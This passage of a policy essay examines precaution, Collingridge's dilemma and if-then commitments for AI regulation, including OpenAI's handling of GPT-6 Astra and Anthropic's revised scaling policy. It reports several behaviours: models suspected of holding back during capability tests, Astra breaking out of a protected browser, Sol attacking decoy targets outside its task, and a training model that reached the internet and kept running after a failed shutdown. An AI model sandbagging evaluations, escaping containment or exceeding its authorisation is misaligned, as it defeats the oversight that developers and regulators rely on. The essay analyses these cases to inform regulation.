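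Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that four of them were false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one recipient in 100,000 a paralysing illness. Regulators also acted against the sweetener saccharin, which caused cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not operate in people. The other two false alarms concerned food irradiation and a disease of maize. Most of the remaining 84 cases, they concluded, were real risks, were still in dispute, or had never led to any regulation.

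The review is good evidence that many alleged false alarms are not false alarms. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistakes, because it covered only cases that critics had called false alarms and would have missed a needless rule that nobody complained about. Some mistakes are also hard to discover, since a ban can prevent the exposure that would have shown a substance to be safe. Hansen and Tickner did not count disputed cases as false alarms, so a ban on something harmless could go uncounted for decades. Tickner had earlier co-edited a book on how to implement the precautionary principle, which gave him a stake in the answer.

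Critics' best counterexamples are cases where the risk was real but the response did harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that about 1,280 more people had died by 2014 because they could no longer afford enough heating. Hansen and Tickner's review puts such trade-offs in a separate category. That is reasonable for a study of false alarms, but Sunstein's objection to precaution is largely about trade-offs, so the review mostly doesn't address it.

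Golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, is a more contested case. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman blamed its delay for the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. Other researchers think the rice was late mainly because early varieties grew poorly. If they are right, looser regulation would have saved far fewer of those years.

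These cases don't show whether precaution *often* backfires. A fair test would track the outcomes of every precautionary rule a regulator issued in some period, including the forgotten ones.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the cost of error

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know enough about its effects to decide how. By the time they know the effects, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The early internet is a good example.

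Collingridge did not conclude that governments should always act early or always wait. He advised them to prefer decisions that they can recognise as mistaken and reverse cheaply. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $p$ be the probability that a danger is real. If it is, acting now rather than waiting $D$ years for better evidence prevents a net harm of $h$ per year. If it is not, the rule costs $c$ per year until the government repeals it after $T$ years. Acting now is better if

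$$p\,hD > (1-p)\,cT, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{cT}{cT + hD}$$

Suppose $h$ is 4 units, $D$ is three years and $c$ is 2 units. If a mistaken rule would last 20 years, the government should act only if the danger is at least 77% likely. If it can repeal the rule after four years, 40% is enough. A government that repeals its mistakes sooner can therefore act on weaker evidence. The formula fails when either error is irreversible, for instance if the harm is a catastrophe or the rule permanently drives an industry abroad.

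Expiry dates are the most direct way to shorten $T$, because the rule ends unless legislators vote to keep it. But they can also end good rules. The American ban on assault weapons passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit. Researchers could not reliably measure its effect in that time, and Congress let it lapse. An AI law could lapse too if it expired during a quiet period, when officials cannot tell whether the rule worked or the danger was small. An expiry date therefore suits expensive restrictions better than cheap reporting duties, and it should fall after the evidence is due. The government would also have to fund the study that legislators will need when they vote.

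Review clauses are safer but weaker, since officials can review a rule and leave it unchanged. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. SB 813 goes further and requires the agency to revise its own criteria for auditors as technology and standards develop. Scheduled reviews can also miss the problem. The Act's yearly review of its lists would not have dealt with late standards, and the Omnibus came from a general campaign to cut the burden of EU regulation.

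Delegated thresholds are the fastest of the three. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold from 2027 onward, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint that the rules must "keep pace with the technology". Critics of the federal FRONTIER Act object to this kind of flexibility. Requiring legislators to approve every change would reassure these critics but give up most of the speed. The European procedure is a sensible compromise, since elected bodies can block a change but do not have to approve it.

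## Agreeing in advance which evidence triggers which response

One legislator may expect AI models to be able to coach amateurs through making a biological weapon within a year, while another thinks they never will. Both can vote for a rule requiring strict safeguards for any model with this ability. The worried legislator expects the safeguards to be required soon, while the sceptic expects the rule to add little beyond the cost of testing models. Holden Karnofsky makes this case for if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it.

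The academics who called for evidence-based AI policy in 2025 also proposed agreeing in advance which evidence should trigger which response. They noted that governments already use such protocols in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. For example, a town can agree to evacuate when the river reaches a certain height, so that it doesn't have to debate the decision during a flood.

The two legislators still have to agree on how bad the harm would be and whether the safeguards would work. Someone who thinks filters on AI models are useless will oppose the rule whatever the test shows.

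### A complete trigger

In Karnofsky's main example, the dangerous ability is giving advice good enough that a malicious person would have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model could give such advice would have to prevent determined users from extracting it and terrorists from stealing the model. A developer that could do neither would not be allowed to release or even store the model.

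Nobody can run the ideal test, because the participants would have to make real weapons. Karnofsky suggests laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or a trial in which a human expert plays a future AI over a chat service. The trial would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Testers could then turn the conversations into questions for quick automated tests.

A government rule has seven parts: a harm, a capability that would enable it, a test, a threshold, a measure, a deadline, and someone with the authority to enforce the rule. This invented example concerns hacking, which is easier to test than biology.

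| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Attacks that shut down several hospitals at once |
| Capability | Taking over a defended hospital network without human help |
| Test | 200 attempts on simulated networks with active defenders, every three months, with the model's refusals switched off |
| Threshold | 13 successes |
| Measure | Only vetted security staff may use the model's full hacking abilities, and the developer may not publish its weights |
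| Deadline | One month after the result |
| Authority | A regulator that can suspend sales, and must publish its reasons if it takes no action after a positive test |

A regulator under pressure can ignore the result unless it has a duty to give reasons. The threshold of 6.5% of attempts seems low because it allows for test error and the speed of AI progress.

### False alarms, misses and the safety margin

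Suppose the government considers a model dangerous if it takes over the network in 20% of attempts, and tolerable if it does so in 10%. The obvious rule is to run 50 attempts and act if at least 10 succeed. But luck has a large effect on 50 attempts. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ independent attempts is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

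This gives the following error rates for three possible rules.

| Act if the model succeeds in at least | Chance of missing a dangerous model (20%) | Chance of a false alarm for a tolerable model (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 attempts | 44% | 2% |
| 6 of 50 attempts | 5% | 38% |
| 30 of 200 attempts | 3% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 6 catches nearly all the dangerous models but causes many false alarms. If testers examined 20 models a year and two were dangerous, they could expect about nine alarms, seven of them false. Developers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Running 200 attempts reduces both false alarms and missed dangerous models, but costs four times as much.

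More attempts don't help if the model holds back. A model that could succeed on 20% of attempts but succeeds on only 10% during the test would pass the 200-attempt version about 98% of the time.

Models also improve between tests. Suppose further training and better tools raise the success rate by two percentage points a month. A model that narrowly passes faces its next test three months later, the result takes another month, and the developer then has a month to comply. By then the success rate has risen by 10 points. The government therefore has to act at

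$$\text{trigger level} = L - g\,(T + r + d)$$

where $L$ is the dangerous level, $g$ the monthly improvement, $T$ the time between tests, $r$ the wait for results and $d$ the deadline. With these numbers, the trigger level is $20 - 2 \times (3 + 1 + 1) = 10\%$. Karnofsky calls such a margin a "buffer".

A model with a true success rate of 10% might score lower in the test by chance. A threshold of 13 successes in 200 attempts misses such a model only about 3% of the time, but it also catches about a fifth of models with a true success rate of 5%, which are far from dangerous. The government could reduce these false alarms by making developers build the safeguards in advance and by testing every month. The delay would then fall from five months to two, and the margin from 10 points to four. A sudden jump in the success rate could exceed any fixed margin, so testers should also examine every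 major new model before its release.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

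For the Critical level, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply this rule to Astra, then unreleased. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, although a reader of the framework might have expected a complete halt. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that a model is Critical. It could also say that it specified stronger safeguards at once, so the condition for a halt no longer applied. But the promise to halt means very little if a company can write the standard on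 the day it needs one.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. This is strong evidence of the capability, because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had discovered. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer underneath.

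OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

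The framework allows such a release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also never attacked decoy targets outside its task, which Sol tried to do in 56% of tests. These are big improvements, but the framework doesn't set a number for "sufficiently", so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5%, together with OpenAI's filters and monitoring, met the standard, or whether OpenAI would also have accepted 80%.

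### What caused the pauses of August and September

For two weeks that summer, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, links the pause only to the break-in. Neither post gives the pause's start date. If the pause began before 6 August, when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, the Critical threshold can't have been the original cause.

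The framework had no rule for a break-in. The nearest clause only commits OpenAI to review safeguards that seem not to be working. Astra was also not involved in the incident. The threshold did make some difference, because OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools once it thought the model might be Critical. The company also kept its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August, and restarted it four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

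The September pause followed another incident. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. Under a rule in place since August, OpenAI staff were expected to pause suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

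OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. No published threshold required this wider pause. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's AI testers had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models a limited connection.

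Events therefore explain the pauses better than pre-set rules do, although the Astra threshold contributed to the caution in August. The incidents also led to new rules. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI built a control system that can stop a model within 35 seconds and blocks all requests if the system itself fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

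Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. This decision did not depend on a capability threshold either, and a framework built around what models can do may miss a tendency to exceed authorisation.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

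Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the firmest of the company frameworks. When Karnofsky described it in 2024, it required the company to pause development and release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

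Karnofsky had suggested that early voluntary commitments could include a similar escape clause, for use when a developer that had not made the commitment was close to building more capable models. He hoped nobody would need it soon. But the leading companies are now so close in capability that Anthropic's exception could apply most of the time.

Even so, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later chose to delay training its next models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but a government can't plan around a delay that depends on managers' judgment at the time.

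### Triggers in law and the White House accord

In 2024 Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to turn tested company practices into rules within about two years. By December 2026 the laws contained some parts of a trigger, but developers still chose the most important numbers.

The EU's clearest trigger is computing power. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Computing power is easier to measure than hacking ability. It is a poor guide to danger, but that matters less when crossing the threshold leads to testing rather than a ban.

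The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to a full if-then commitment. Developers that sign it define levels of risk in terms of capabilities and decide in advance which risks they will accept. As Mougan and colleagues point out, the Code also requires more extensive tests depending on the results of lighter ones. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but the developer sets the risk levels, and a regulator that wants to challenge them has to show that they are too lax.

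California's SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to publish its thresholds for identifying catastrophic risks, explain its safeguards and follow its own framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI keeps a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on the legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them and may define catastrophic risk differently. Having two documents probably makes it harder for a regulator to enforce the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at the Critical level, because OpenAI can describe that framework as going beyond what the law requires.

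On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could check whether a company had kept its own promises. The accord would be much stronger if the companies had also agreed on a test result that would oblige them to stop.

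OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to that at the end of November. InfoCom reports that they want shared limits on capability, and want every company to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass one. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

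### Thresholds that move

A company can rewrite its threshold just as a model reaches it. OpenAI expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August, with Astra possibly at that level, it said the revision was still to come. The company did accept a real burden, since it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But it was deciding what the Critical level required while it had a commercial reason to release Astra.

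*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this objection further. It argues that people writing triggers in 2020 would have demanded a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and that AI has now met or nearly met all the conditions they would have listed. Nobody made these commitments, so the post can list triggers that models are already known to have met. Deception in a contrived experiment might also have been a bad reason to stop all AI development. Still, there is a real danger, as the post says, that people get used to each new ability and move the threshold.

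Karnofsky replies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that early commitments are prototypes and that many of today's tests and safeguards may soon look misguided. He argues for releasing commitments early and revising them repeatedly. That is reasonable as long as people can tell whether a developer is revising a commitment because it has learned something or because it is backing away. One simple rule would let a developer tighten its thresholds at once but make it wait six months before loosening them, so that a model already in training would still face the old rule.

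Someone also has to apply the rule. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a government trigger should not depend on how a company organises its staff.

### Unclear tests and harms without a warning sign

Tests may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outside evaluators disagreed about its biological abilities. One group found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, another found a mixture of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI did find more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, but this does not prove that the model held back.

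The rule can specify in advance what happens after an unclear test result. Karnofsky accepts that nobody may ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so restricting every model until someone does could leave them all restricted indefinitely. An unclear result should lead to cheap, reversible measures and a deadline for a better test. The biological safeguards of 2025 roughly followed this pattern, since developers added them without proof of danger and could remove them later.

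For other harms, testers have nothing suitable to measure. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that are measurable and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because persuasion did not meet these criteria. If AI slowly made voters easier to mislead, perhaps no single test result would justify a response. Governments would do better to monitor such harms and regulate them in the ordinary way.

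A trigger can also be an event instead of a capability. A government could require that if a model reaches the internet without permission during a test, the developer stops similar tests until an outsider has checked the test environment's isolation. Such a rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have made the response predictable. Event triggers would work badly for a harm so large that the first event is a catastrophe.

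### Rivals who made no promise

A developer that keeps its safety commitments may lose customers to a rival that made none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

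These conditions are stricter than a general right to escape, but if every company had the same clause, the least careful developer could gradually lower the standards of all the others. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether the condition is met. A regulator could decide instead, and could require all developers in its jurisdiction to meet the same standard.

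The rule would not apply to foreign developers unless they wanted to sell in the country. A government can often accept this for a measure such as limiting hacking tools to vetted users, because fewer criminals will have easy access even if some switch to a foreign model. A long halt in development is harder to justify, since it could leave the most capable models with developers who accept no limits. The government should therefore decide in advance how long its own companies must wait if others continue.
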